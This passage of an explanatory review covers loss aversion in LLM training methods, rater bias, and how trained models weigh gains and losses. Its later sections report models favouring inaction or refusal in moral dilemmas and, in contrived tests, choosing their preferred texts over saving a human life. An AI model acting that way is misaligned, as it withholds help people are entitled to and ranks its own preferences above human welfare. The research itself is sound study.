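Value rises as the model becomes more likely to give a good answer or less likely to give a bad one. Ethayarajh and colleagues replaced the power function in prospect theory with the logistic function because the exponent made training unstable. The logistic curve flattens at both ends, so the model learns little from answers it already handles well or from labels so surprising that they are probably mistakes. The setting β, usually 0.1, controls how quickly the curve flattens.

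Two weights, λ_D and λ_U, replace the loss-aversion coefficient. Both are 1 by default, which makes the method symmetrical. With z₀ at zero, doubling the probability of a good answer raises its value from 0.5 to 0.517, and halving the probability of a bad answer raises its value by the same amount.

### Choosing the weights

When one label is more common than the other, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend adjusting the weights. If n_D and n_U are the numbers of desirable and undesirable answers, λ_D n_D should be between 1 and 1.5 times λ_U n_U. Suppose a developer has 1,000 good labels and 100 bad ones:

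| Setting | Weight on each good label | Weight on each bad label | Total for good | Total for bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 1 | 1 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Recommended | 1 | 7.5 | 1,000 | 750 |

At the start of training, when the model is identical to the reference model, each label pushes the log-probability of its answer up or down with a force of λ_D or λ_U times β/4. With β = 0.1, the good labels push up with a total force of 25. The bad labels push down with a total force of 2.5 under the default weights and 18.75 under the recommended ones.

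A weight of 7.5 only makes up for the shortage of bad labels, so it doesn't show extreme loss aversion. The good labels still have more influence overall. To give the bad labels 2.25 times the total influence of the good ones, the developer would have to set λ_U to 22.5. If she had 100 good labels and 1,000 bad ones instead, the same recommendation would put the large weight, about 13.3, on the good labels. We therefore can't infer a developer's view of harm from λ_U = 7.5 unless she also reports how many labels of each kind she had.

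Ethayarajh and colleagues also varied the weights on a dataset with equal numbers of good and bad answers. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K, a test of mathematical reasoning, and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult tasks:

| Weight on a bad label relative to a good one | GSM8K | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 47.0 | 30.5 |
| 1.33 | 52.0 | 50.6 |
| 1 | 53.5 | 52.6 |
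| 0.75 | 52.0 | 45.4 |
| 0.5 | 43.0 | 45.3 |

Equal weights did best on both tests. A relative weight of 2, the closest to the textbook value of λ for people, did worst by far on BIG-Bench Hard. On two other tests, of general knowledge and programming, changing the weights moved scores by less than three points. With unbalanced data from three other datasets, the best setting gave good labels more total influence than bad ones, in a ratio of 4 to 3.

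Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that good answers matter more because most benchmarks reward giving good answers more than avoiding bad ones. They say that giving the bad labels more total influence may work better for a task like preventing toxic language. The best weight therefore depends on what the developer wants the model to do, and people's loss aversion doesn't determine it.

### Loss aversion in other training methods

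Ethayarajh and colleagues also prove that two very common methods, direct preference optimization (DPO) and the clipped version of proximal policy optimization (PPO), belong to a family they call human-aware losses. A "loss" here is the quantity that training minimizes. Roughly, a method belongs to the family if it measures r from some reference point and passes the result through a function that never decreases. That function can be a straight line, so belonging to the family doesn't imply loss aversion, which depends on the shape of each method's function.

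DPO trains the language model directly on comparisons, with the rejected answer as the reference point. Its value function is log σ(z), where z is the preferred answer's lead over the rejected one. Starting from zero, a lead of 1 adds 0.38, while falling behind by 1 subtracts 0.62, which is 1.6 times as much. For a change of 2, the ratio is 2.5. DPO's curve is steeper for losses, but no single λ describes it because the ratio depends on the size of the change.

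In PPO the asymmetry comes from a limit on the credit a model can get for one update. With a typical setting, a good word gets no further credit once it is 20 per cent more likely than before, but nothing limits the penalty if it becomes less likely. A rise of 50 per cent therefore counts as a gain of 0.2, while a fall of 50 per cent counts as a loss of 0.5. The limit is meant to keep training stable, and any resemblance to human loss aversion is a side effect.

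It isn't clear that the resemblance helps. Ethayarajh and colleagues compared two human-aware methods, DPO and a simplified PPO, with two methods that aren't human-aware. The human-aware methods did at least as well at every model size, but significantly better only for models with 13 billion parameters or more. The methods also differ in many other ways, so the resemblance may not explain the gain. In a more direct test, the researchers gave KTO DPO's curve, which is steeper for losses, and KTO's scores fell by 11.0 points on GSM8K and 9.4 on BIG-Bench Hard. This test doesn't isolate loss aversion either, because DPO's curve also never flattens for large losses, so mislabelled answers keep affecting the model.

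The larger problem is that these methods define a loss differently from prospect theory, in which someone loses money. In KTO, r falls when an answer becomes less likely than it was under the reference model. If advice to take a lethal dose of a drug becomes half as likely, its r is −0.69, the same as for a clumsy joke that becomes half as likely. Nobody is worse off in either case, and if raters disliked the answer, the developer wanted it to become less likely. The weights also depend on an answer's label, not on whether it counts as a loss. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that an answer labeled good keeps the weight λ_D even when it has fallen below the reference point. They add that people almost certainly don't judge text with the value function that describes their bets.

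A higher score on a mathematics test is therefore no reason to keep a human bias. It is evidence that a certain curve helps a model learn mathematics, not that the woman was right to refuse her £150 bet. Other work from 2026 finds that errors can be especially useful in training, for reasons unrelated to welfare. *GRAIL* (2026) describes a method that gives extra weight to the most influential parts of a model's solutions. It worked best when the researchers applied it only to wrong solutions, where the influential parts were concentrated in a few places. In *EAPO* (2026), the weight on bad samples determined how good the model could become, while the weight on good samples determined how stable its training was. Bad samples seem to be informative here, much as an observer learns more about someone's character from a theft than from an honest act.

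### Adding distorted probabilities

KTO leaves out the other half of prospect theory, which describes how people misjudge probabilities. Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025) add it in *Humanline*. In their example, a bet has a 60 per cent chance of winning $50 and a 20 per cent chance of winning $100, but a person might treat these chances as 50 and 30 per cent because she overweights the extreme outcome. They argue that people misjudge what a language model is likely to write in the same way, and that training data should be selected to match these perceived probabilities. They also prove that the limit in PPO is a special case of this selection.

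The method changes an existing one, such as DPO or KTO, in two ways. Every few steps, it replaces the reference model with a recent version of the model being trained. And when it calculates how much more or less likely each word has become, it caps the change at a factor of about 4.5 in either direction.

In instruction-following tests, models trained on their own fresh answers won 1.3 to 1.6 times as often as models trained on a fixed dataset. With the two changes, models trained on the fixed dataset did just as well. In mathematics, the researchers could collect new answers 64 times less often without any drop in performance.

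But most of Humanline's improvement in following instructions came from updating the reference model, rather than from the cap, which represents distorted probabilities. The gains in mathematics also suggest that the method mainly makes training more efficient, since a proof or a sum is correct regardless of how people perceive it. Liu and colleagues reply that mathematical reasoning is still expressed in human language, but accept that nobody has shown that prospect theory carries over from money to text. Even if it does, developers can't use Humanline to decide how much weight to put on bad outcomes, because the cap is the same in both directions.

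### Separate labels for harm

Developers can openly design training to make harm count for more than benefit. In *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), raters judged which of two answers was more helpful and, separately, which was more harmful. They also labelled each answer safe or unsafe, under a written rule that an answer was safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. This rule is already asymmetrical, because a single risk makes an answer unsafe however useful it is.

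The safety labels supply the zero point that comparisons lack. Dai and colleagues treat each label as a comparison with an imaginary answer on the border between safe and unsafe, whose harm score is 0. A "cost model" then learns to give unsafe answers harm scores above 0 and safe answers scores below 0. Training maximizes the language model's helpfulness score minus a multiplier times its harm score. The multiplier rises while average harm is above a set limit and falls while it is below.

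This multiplier differs from λ because it depends on how difficult it is to stay within the limit. If a model easily learns never to explain how to make a nerve agent, the multiplier can fall almost to zero, even though such an explanation would do enormous harm.

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, found a flaw in the cost model. Five safe answers to one prompt produce ten comparisons but only five safety labels. Training on the comparisons pushes the scores apart, and can push the least safe answer above zero, the threshold for harm, even though it is harmless. They train on the labels alone, and apply a penalty with a fixed weight only when average harm exceeds the limit. With a weight of 10, exceeding the limit by 0.5 subtracts 5 points, but staying 0.5 below it adds nothing. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*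 (2025) keeps a cost model with its threshold at zero, but aims to satisfy the limit with high probability.

*Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (Gong, Varakantham and Kumar, 2026) turns a KTO-style loss into a safety constraint for simulated robots and cars. People or a program label short stretches of behaviour as safe or unsafe, and each label has its own weight. The system must match the labels with an average probability at or above a set threshold. When the researchers raised this threshold from 0.55 to 0.95 in a drone task, the score for unsafe behaviour fell from 2.21 to 0.72, where anything below 1 counts as safe, while the reward fell only from 0.60 to 0.54.

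They also tested whether separate safety labels are worth collecting. In two driving tasks with real human feedback, 85 per cent of the system's behaviour was safe when it learned with the labels, compared with 77 per cent when it learned from people's overall preferences. The difference is small and so was the test, but the result suggests that a single overall judgment can hide how much people care about safety.

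### Do raters punish bad answers more than they reward good ones?

Raters could also introduce the asymmetry by weighing bad outcomes more heavily than good ones when they score answers. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) predicts that raters' biases will make it harder for reward models to learn what people really value. It suggests either avoiding situations where the bias is extreme or modelling the bias and correcting for it, which requires knowing how large it is. A direct test would check whether advice that costs the user £50 lowers the score more than matched advice that saves £50 raises it. Researchers don't appear to have published such a test.

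The closest measurement is in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025), where ten reward models scored every word and word fragment in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" In eight of the ten, the score changed more steeply with how positive a word was than with how negative it was. These eight models made finer distinctions among good things than among bad ones, the opposite of the negative differentiation that Rozin and Royzman describe in people.

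When the researchers asked for the worst thing ever, the pattern reversed on average, though only five models showed the reversal. The asymmetry therefore depends at least partly on the question. Christian and colleagues suspect that it comes from asking raters which answer is better and never which is worse. They warn that this could make reward models less sensitive to harmful answers, where sensitivity matters most. The models' rankings of people, things and ideas also matched the public's more closely at the top than at the bottom. Most of the models ranked the Holocaust, which people had put last, well above last place.

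Low scores don't always indicate harm either. The words that one model scored lowest included "murderers" and "Hitler", but several models also gave very low scores to ordinary names for minority groups. Christian and colleagues think this is because such names often appear in answers that raters reject as unsafe. A large gap in scores may therefore reflect how often words appear in harmful contexts, and a system that treated the gap as a measure of suffering would be badly wrong.

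Ratings of harm are unreliable in other ways too. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found that removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6 per cent of prompts. Removing them also moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. The inconsistency skewed ratings in a particular direction, so collecting more ratings wouldn't average it out. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes that psychological strain could also shift raters' preferences systematically, but testing this would require data on individual raters or controlled experiments.

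Even a clear asymmetry in the ratings could have several causes. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* shows that what raters value, what they pay attention to and what they choose by habit can each produce the same choices. Whatever the raters' biases are, they don't seem to give finished models the textbook degree of loss aversion. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) reports loss-aversion coefficients (λ) between 0.88 and 1.59.

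A developer can check how much of the asymmetry comes from the wording of the question. She can give all her raters the same pairs of answers, ask half of the raters which answer is better and the other half which is worse, and train a separate reward model on each group's choices. If harmful answers score much further below the others in the second model than in the first, the size of the gap depends on the wording and isn't a reliable measure of how much weight raters put on harm.

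## Measuring the asymmetry in a trained language model

The language models that researchers tested in 2026 mostly gave losses and gains about the same weight when choosing between bets. When asked how winning or losing a sum would feel, most gave the stronger rating to the gain, which is the opposite of a negativity bias. But the results depend on how the researcher asks, and an added paragraph can make a nearly neutral model choose as if it were strongly loss averse.

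### A procedure for testing a model

A developer can test a finished model in five steps:

1. Ask for feeling ratings, choices and moral trade-offs in separate conversations, so that the model can't adjust one answer to fit another. For a moral trade-off, ask what share of people would have to be happy for a world to be better than no world, and also what share would have to be unhappy for it to be worse.
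2. Vary the stakes. Gains and losses should cover the same range and come in random order, because unequal ranges and rising lists distort λ in people and may do so in models.
3. Ask about each outcome alone, then about all of them in one prompt.
4. Swap the order of the options, and describe the same final amounts once as gains and once as losses.
5. Estimate λ from bets that mix a gain with a loss, and check that the fitted formula predicts the model's choices.

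The check in the last step is necessary because software will return a precise λ even when it is meaningless. Suppose a model takes every bet that makes money on average and declines every bet whose gain and loss are equal. If the closest favourable bet in the test offers a gain of £10 against a loss of £9, any λ from just above 1 to 1.11 predicts all its choices. The model may have no loss aversion and simply decline when neither option is better. If a model answers almost at random, no λ predicts its choices well.

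### Ratings and choices about the same sums

Joseph Marks and Marius Vollberg carried out much of this procedure for *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*. They adapted an experiment in which Charpentier and colleagues found that people felt gains and losses of the same size equally strongly. In June 2026, they asked nine chat models how it would feel to win or lose amounts between £0.20 and £12. They put each question in a fresh prompt, and the models answered on a scale from −50 (very unhappy) to +50 (very happy). The models also made 90 choices between a 50-50 bet and a sure amount. The researchers repeated both tasks 30 times per model with different sets of bets.

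The table gives the fitted rating for £1, the λ from the mixed bets, and the share of all choices that the same kind of formula predicted.

| Model | Winning £1 | Losing £1 | λ | Choices predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | +37.7 | −13.4 | 1.04 | 92% |
| GPT-4o mini | +47.9 | −29.8 | 0.88 | 76% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +24.7 | −8.0 | 1.59 | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +25.0 | −17.2 | 1.19 | 87% |
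| Grok 4.3 | +27.8 | −21.3 | 1.08 | 93% |
| GPT-5 nano | +26.7 | −23.0 | 1.03 | 95% |
| Kimi K2.5 | +18.4 | −15.3 | 1.05 | 93% |
| GPT-5.2 | +14.0 | −12.7 | 1.08 | 94% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | +22.0 | −23.3 | 1.03 | 73% |

Eight of the nine models rated the gain more strongly than the loss. Llama 3.1 70B rated losses more strongly below about £2 and gains more strongly above it. The ratings depended surprisingly little on the amount. A £10 win scores only 7 per cent higher than a £1 win in GPT-4o mini's formula, but more than three times as high in the formula for how people expected to feel in the original experiment.

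Marks and Vollberg don't treat these ratings as evidence that models feel anything, but a developer might still use them to forecast a user's feelings. Gemini 3 Flash rated wins of £6 or more at about +50 and losses of that size at about −25. A savings program that relied on these ratings would accept an even chance of winning £6 or losing £12, because the average rating is ½ × 50 − ½ × 25 = +12.5, even though the bet loses £3 on average. The researchers asked models only about their own feelings, so a model might do better if asked about the user's.

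The two models with the lowest and highest λ, 0.88 and 1.59, gave the least reliable estimates. Llama 4 Maverick took 32 per cent of the bets that were better than the sure amount on average and 23 per cent of those that were worse. Its overall rate of gambling predicted its choices better than any formula based on money. GPT-4o mini took more than half of the worse bets. Without these two models, λ ranges from 1.03 to 1.19, far below the textbook value for people.

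Even the 1.19 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 overstates the asymmetry at stakes above £1. Its fitted exponents were 0.97 for gains and 0.91 for losses, so a loss weighs 1.19 times as much as an equal gain at £1 but only about 1.05 times as much at £10.

The five models that most reliably picked the option with the higher average had λs between 1.03 and 1.08. They are also the five above 90 per cent in the last column. GPT-4o mini and the two Llama models are old, and developers have since released stronger models than any in the table. The newer models may well be just as neutral about simple bets, since they can easily calculate an average, but this is a guess from the pattern in the table.

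Marks and Vollberg also tried to predict each model's choices from its own ratings. For most models, a formula based on ratings predicted choices less well than one based on money. The ratings formula did better for Llama 4 Maverick, but the researchers think this is only because it is flexible enough to fit erratic choices. It also did better for Kimi K2.5 when that model could see its earlier ratings as it chose, though a separate money formula for each of the 30 runs did slightly better still. A developer therefore can't assume that a model will choose in line with its ratings.

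### Rated alone or side by side

Two of the models, GPT-5 nano and Kimi K2.5, also rated all the amounts together in one prompt, and their ratings became almost proportional to the money. The gap between gains and losses disappeared for GPT-5 nano and reversed for Kimi K2.5, which now gave 5.9 points to a £1 loss and 4.6 to a £1 gain. The reversal mostly affected small sums, since Kimi's formula gives about 44 points to a £10 loss and 42 to a £10 gain.

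When the models rated amounts one at a time but could see their earlier answers, the results fell in between. Marks and Vollberg found a similar pattern with percentage changes in a stock's price. Rises got stronger ratings than equal falls when the models rated each change alone, but neither model showed a significant gap once it could compare changes.

The symmetry in the combined list is weak evidence that GPT-5 nano treats gains and losses alike, because in 25 of its 30 runs the model repeated the amounts, giving +12 for winning £12 and −12 for losing £12. This is a consistent way to use the scale, but it shows only that the model can copy a number and its sign. Amounts too large for the scale, such as £340, would prevent the model from copying them.

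Developers should test a model in the format in which they will use it, because we can't treat either format as the true measure of the model's weighting. A program that sends alerts about one stock at a time resembles the first test, and a program that ranks a whole portfolio resembles the second.

### Copying a bias from the prompt

Yechiam and Tarabeih measured how much a model's λ shifts when it reads one of the meta-analyses of loss aversion. They offered the model 50-50 bets to win $6 or lose an amount that rose from $2 to $10, and ran each version 100 times.

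| Text in the prompt | λ for GPT-4o | λ for Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.09 | gain seeking |
| Abstract reporting a λ of 1.96 in people | 1.79 | 1.17 |
| Abstract reporting a λ of 1.07 in people | 1.04 | 1.05 |
| Full paper reporting 1.96 | 1.52 | not tested |
| Full paper reporting 1.07 | 1.08 | not tested |

With an abstract reporting a λ of 1.31, the number of accepted bets was between the numbers for the other two abstracts. The effect was much larger in GPT-4o, which accepted about twice as many bets after the abstract reporting the weakest loss aversion as after the one reporting the strongest. In Qwen the difference was 9 per cent.

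GPT-4o's unprompted 1.09 probably doesn't indicate any loss aversion. Yechiam and Tarabeih calculated λ by dividing the prize by the smallest loss the model refused and by the largest it accepted, then averaging the two results. A model that accepts a loss of $5 but declines to risk $6 to win $6 gets (6/6 + 6/5)/2 = 1.1, even if it declines only because the bet offers no advantage. The 1.79 is a real change, because it corresponds roughly to accepting a loss of $3 and refusing one of $4, and the refused bet would gain $1 on average.

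A change of this size could reverse GPT-4o's decision on the woman's £150 bet, which is worth taking only if λ is below 1.5. If GPT-4o weighted large sums as it does small ones, it would accept the bet for her when given nothing to read, but refuse it after reading the abstract that reported strong loss aversion.

The prompts told the models to answer using only the text provided, so a model given only a description of how people choose may be following instructions when it chooses the same way. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about what happens when a program retrieves such a paper in a web search.

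The models also copied the reported choices when Yechiam and Tarabeih described an invented experiment to them and then asked about the same bets. GPT-4o had a λ of 1.26 after reading about a loss-averse sample of 10,583 people and 1.22 after reading about a loss-averse sample of 43. Its λ was 1.07 after a gain-seeking sample of either size. Qwen's λ was 1.74 after either loss-averse sample, and 0.94 and 0.93 after the large and small gain-seeking samples. Sample size had no significant effect, though it should have, because a 60 per cent majority among 43 people could easily be chance.

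The models also inferred preferences from choices that didn't show any. Yechiam and Tarabeih invented two currencies of equal value, Tenits and Tanas, and told the models that people preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas. That choice can be explained by the larger amount alone. Yet both models then favoured Tenits when choosing for themselves, about as strongly as when told that people preferred 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas. A system that learns values this way could pick up loss aversion from people who had only turned down bad bets.

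Showing all the bets at once reduced the copying. When GPT-4o answered six bets together, the reported behaviour of other people changed its answer only for the bet with equal gains and losses, where copying does not lower the expected payoff. Newer models that work through the arithmetic before answering may copy less.

### Reasoning, framing and fear

Training a model to reason seems to make it choose more by average payoff. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, compared 20 models with 360 Americans on three pairs of options. They varied the order of the options, described outcomes as gains or losses, and gave either the odds or a list of past results. They also asked some models to explain their choices.

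Among the best-known models, those trained to reason, such as GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, chose almost exactly as someone who cared only about the average payoff would. Order and framing barely affected them. Both affected conversational models, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and switching between gains and losses affected these models more than it affected people. Asking for a one-sentence explanation brought most conversational models closer to choosing by average payoff, but asking for a mathematical explanation often worked less well. None of these models is current.

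Ge and colleagues partly separated the effects of training by comparing open models from the same family. The versions trained in mathematical reasoning followed the average payoff more closely than the ordinary chat versions, which suggests that this training accounts for the difference.

The study also shows that a fitted λ can fail badly. In a choice between two losses, doubling λ has the same effect as making the model twice as consistent. For several reasoning models, the standard fit put λ at 1,000, the highest value allowed. The researchers then replaced λ with separate measures of consistency for gains and for losses. GPT-4.1 scored 205 for gains and 0.01 for losses when given the odds, but 0.01 for gains and 39 for losses when shown past results. A score of 0.01 means the model chose almost at random, so neither pair of scores measures how much weight it gives a loss.

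Emotional prompts can be just as disruptive. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with its reasoning switched on. Without an emotional prompt, the model showed little loss aversion in mixed bets. When a prompt asked it to simulate fear, it refused every such bet.

We can't calculate λ if the model refused every gamble that risked a loss. If the best one offered a £50 gain against a £10 loss, we would know only that λ was above 5. Even this assumes that the model was avoiding losses. It was probably avoiding gambles in general, because the fear prompt also made it refuse nearly all gambles that offered only gains, where λ has no effect.

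Tak and colleagues also induced fear by shifting the model's activations in a direction associated with that emotion. This had a milder effect, because the model required a fixed extra gain before it would accept any risk of loss. Suppose the extra amount is £3 and the model otherwise weighs gains and losses equally. It needs a gain of £5 to risk £2, a ratio of 2.5, but a gain of only £103 to risk £100, a ratio of 1.03. A developer who measured λ with small bets would greatly overestimate the model's caution about large ones.

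### A signed scale for a model's own preferences

Some researchers have looked for an asymmetry in areas other than money, such as how models rank their own conversations. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing*, Richard Ren and colleagues built a scale for this and applied it to 56 models. As Williams (2026) explains in *Do bots feel bad?*, they put two transcripts into a model's prompt as if it had taken part in both, then asked which had made it "more happy / less sad". They estimated a score for each conversation from many such comparisons.

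As in a reward model, comparisons determine only the distances between scores, so the researchers also had to estimate a zero point. On the resulting scale, positive personal reflection scores +2.30, coding +0.70, tedious tasks −0.33, and attempts to get around the model's safety rules −1.63.

These scores don't establish an asymmetry between good and bad. The top score is further from zero than the bottom one, but the two kinds of conversation aren't a matched pair. Writing good news (+1.09) and writing bad news (−0.12) are closer to a matched pair. The good-news score is about nine times as far from zero, but if the true zero were half a point higher, the scores would be +0.59 and −0.62, and the asymmetry would disappear.

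Even if the zero is right, the scores already include any extra weight the model gives to bad conversations, because they come from its preferences. To detect that weight, researchers would need another measure of how large each event is. They could also test for negativity dominance by checking whether a bundle of one conversation at +1 and another at −1 ranks below a neutral one. According to Williams, Ren and colleagues compared bundles, so this test should be feasible.

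The Center for AI Safety also reports that conversations fall below zero more often for larger models than for smaller models from the same family. This difference in frequency doesn't show that larger models give a bad conversation more weight than an equally good one.

Williams argues that the scores may not measure anything like pleasure and pain. They could reflect preferences, judgments about what is appropriate, or the role of a cheerful assistant. When the researchers gave models a tool for ending conversations, models tended to use it more in conversations with low scores. But a model that has learned to treat certain requests as improper might end those conversations and call them sad for the same reason. The link between low scores and ending conversations was also much weaker in some models than in others. And the researchers didn't test whether models try to prolong conversations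 with high scores, which they would need to know to compare how strongly models seek good conversations with how strongly they avoid bad ones.

Other measures agree only moderately with these comparisons. Across 42 models, the average correlation between the comparisons and the models' ratings of their own happiness from 1 to 7 was 0.47. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) found that models' stated preferences often matched their behaviour, but that their answers were generally inconsistent when the prompts changed.

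Williams considers a later experiment by Gilg and colleagues stronger evidence that models represent the value of their options. Changing the internal activations of Gemma 3 27B could make it choose a task it would otherwise have avoided. The same method had no effect in the larger Qwen 3.5 122B. The Gemma result supports only the claim that the model has preferences, since a system can rank tasks without finding any of them pleasant.

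Whatever the scores measure, they are a poor guide to what matters for people. Ren and colleagues created texts designed to score as high as possible. In contrived tests, models chose one of these texts over saving a human life. The Center for AI Safety itself warns against blindly maximizing such preferences.

### Copied, trained or prompted

When people say that a model has inherited a human bias, they may mean that the bias came from the text it was first trained on, from later training, or from the prompt. The evidence differs for each.

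The best evidence that models copy this pattern from text comes from a base model, which has been trained to predict text but not yet to be a helpful assistant. Marks and Vollberg tested one, Llama 3.1 405B, in an earlier version of their experiment. Its average fitted ratings were +41 for winning £5 and −32 for losing £5, so chat training can't be the only reason that models rate gains more strongly. They suggest that the cause may be language, since people use positive emotion words more often than negative ones. If so, the model has inherited how people talk, which differs from how they choose or feel. But this is a single base model, tested with slightly different prompts, and nobody has yet compared its ratings with its training text.

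Base models may also learn from text to represent harm. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) cites work by Tagliabue, Dung and Berg, who found a "pain direction" in the activations of 25 base and instruction-tuned models. This direction responds to harm aimed at the model, including repeated rejection of its work. To show an asymmetry, researchers would also need to compare how a model represents a harm with how it represents an equally large benefit.

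Later training can strengthen or weaken the model's lean toward gains. Raters tend to like agreeable answers, so training on their ratings might strengthen it. Training in mathematical reasoning seems to bring choices closer to neutral.

For choices about money, the prompt had the largest effect. Changing one abstract in the prompt moved GPT-4o's λ from 1.04 to 1.79, while the seven more reliable models in the table ranged only from 1.03 to 1.19. The two studies estimated λ differently, but that can't explain the change within GPT-4o. GPT-4o seems to have learned how to imitate loss-averse people and to do it mainly when a text describes them.

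To find the source of an asymmetry, a developer can ask a base model and the finished model trained from it the same questions, with and without a description of how people choose. An asymmetry that both models show without the description probably comes from the text the base model was trained on, and one that only the finished model shows comes from later training. If the asymmetry appears only with the description, retraining may be unnecessary, but the developer has to test the whole program, including the documents it retrieves and the messages its users write, because testing the model alone will miss the asymmetry.

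## What systems do when harm counts for more than benefit

A system that gives harm extra weight rejects risks that would usually have turned out well, and it tends to leave things as they are. In small simulated worlds, it also does less accidental damage. A system can often get the useful part of this caution by accounting for uncertainty, without giving bad outcomes extra weight.

### A hundred small bets

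Suppose a hundred independent bets come up over a year, each with an even chance of winning £150 or losing £100, and the savings program applies a λ of 1.96 to each. Every bet scores −23, so the program refuses them all. Taking them all would have earned the woman £2,500 on average. She would have lost money overall only if she won fewer than 40, which has a probability of about 1.8 per cent. The chance of losing more than £1,000 is about 0.2 per cent.

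The program could have kept the same λ and applied it to the year's total. The possible overall losses, weighted by their probabilities, come to about £10, and the possible overall gains to about £2,510. The package therefore scores about 2,510 − 1.96 × 10 = +2,490. The program would refuse it only if λ were above about 245.

Setting λ to 1 also makes the program accept the hundred bets. But if α is also 1, the program rates them the same as a single even chance of winning £15,000 or losing £10,000, because both gain £2,500 on average. But the single bet has a 50 per cent chance of losing £10,000, which may be everything she has. The program that applies 1.96 to one bet at a time also rates the two equally, scoring both at −2,300 and refusing both. Only the program that applies λ to the total accepts the hundred bets and refuses the single large bet.

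The 1.8 per cent depends on the bets being independent, and real investments often fall together. If the results of any two bets had a correlation of just 0.1, the chance of an overall loss would be roughly a quarter. A program that corrects for loss aversion but underestimates the correlations will expose its user to a risk that she would have refused and that is missing from its calculations.

The best practical argument for reproducing people's loss aversion is that they may not accept a program that ignores it. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* predicts that systems that only maximise expected returns will make choices their users find unacceptable, and notes that the trading platform Robinhood already lets customers authorise AI agents to trade for them. The paper doesn't test how users react, but two-thirds of the people in Zeif and Yechiam's study turned down an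 even bet on $100, and many of them would presumably object if a program took only slightly better bets with their money. Clients who drop the program after early losses would also miss any later gains.

### Advice to do nothing

People tend to judge causing harm by acting more harshly than allowing equal harm, a tendency psychologists call omission bias. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) reports a stronger omission bias in four models: GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. The models and 285 Americans answered 22 dilemmas on subjects such as assisted suicide, whistleblowing and saving water in a drought. In the moral dilemmas, the models usually endorsed inaction, and more often than the people did.

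In questions about helping others, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required them to act, according to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*. The models also chose it about half the time when it required acting, but they chose it 99.25 per cent of the time on average when it meant carrying on as before, such as staying in a hated job that helps many people.

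Cheung and colleagues found omission bias again in a second study with 474 people and in a third with 491, which used everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit. They then looked for its source by comparing versions of Llama 3.1. Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* that the version trained as a chatbot had a strong omission bias. The pretrained version didn't, and neither did Centaur, a version trained on data from psychology experiments. This suggests that chatbot training produced the bias, though the comparison covers only one family of models, which is now old. Nobody in these studies had to act on the models' advice, so the studies don't show how much it sways people.

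Extra weight on losses can produce the same pattern. *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that advises going ahead with an operation if it is already scheduled, but advises the same patient against scheduling one. Suppose the operation's benefits are worth 5, its harms are worth 4, and losses count double (λ = 2). If nothing is scheduled, scheduling the operation scores 5 − 8 = −3. If the operation is scheduled, cancelling it avoids harms worth 4 but gives up benefits worth 5, which scores 4 − 10 = −6. Both changes score below 0, the score for changing nothing, so the model recommends leaving the schedule as it is in each case.

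But omission bias can also arise without loss aversion. *CogBias* (2026) notes that Kahneman and others linked loss aversion to a preference for the status quo, and that Ritov and Baron separated this preference from omission bias in experiments. A scenario used by Lee and colleagues shows how omission bias and loss aversion can lead to different choices. A driver has badly injured a deer, and a friend in the car knows how to put it down. In one version, the friend will do so only if the driver agrees, and in the other, the friend will do so unless the driver objects. A driver who dislikes acting says nothing in either version, while a driver who counts the deer's death as a loss says nothing in the first but objects in the second to keep it alive.

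Lee and colleagues built 218 such pairs, choosing scenarios on which a panel of simulated moral philosophers disagreed. They count a model as biased toward omission when it chooses inaction in both versions, and toward action when it intervenes in both. In the remaining pairs, the model picks the same outcome both times. The table gives the percentage of pairs in each category.

| Model | Inaction in both | Action in both | Same outcome in both |
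|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55.0 | 0.9 | 44.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.1 | 5.0 | 45.9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 45.0 | 2.3 | 52.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29.8 | 4.6 | 65.6 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 27.4 | 8.4 | 64.2 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 16.5 | 1.4 | 82.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.0 | 4.6 | 84.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.3 | 22.7 | 71.0 |

Random answers would fall in each of the first two columns 25 per cent of the time, so the difference between those columns matters more than the first column alone. By that measure, seven models lean toward inaction and Gemini 2.0 Flash leans toward action. Within each family, the larger model had the lower rate of inaction. The problem is also less common across moral dilemmas generally than in the selected scenarios, where the average rate of double inaction was about 30 per cent, compared with 17 per cent on a random sample from the full pool.

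The test has another weakness. Doing nothing is always the "no" answer, so a model that merely favours that word will look biased toward omission. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found this preference in an earlier generation of models, which leaned toward "no" whether it meant agreeing or disagreeing. Cheung and colleagues treated the preference for "no" as a separate bias. 404 Media reports that rewording a question moved people's answers by 4.6 percentage points on average, and the models' by 9.8 to 33.7.

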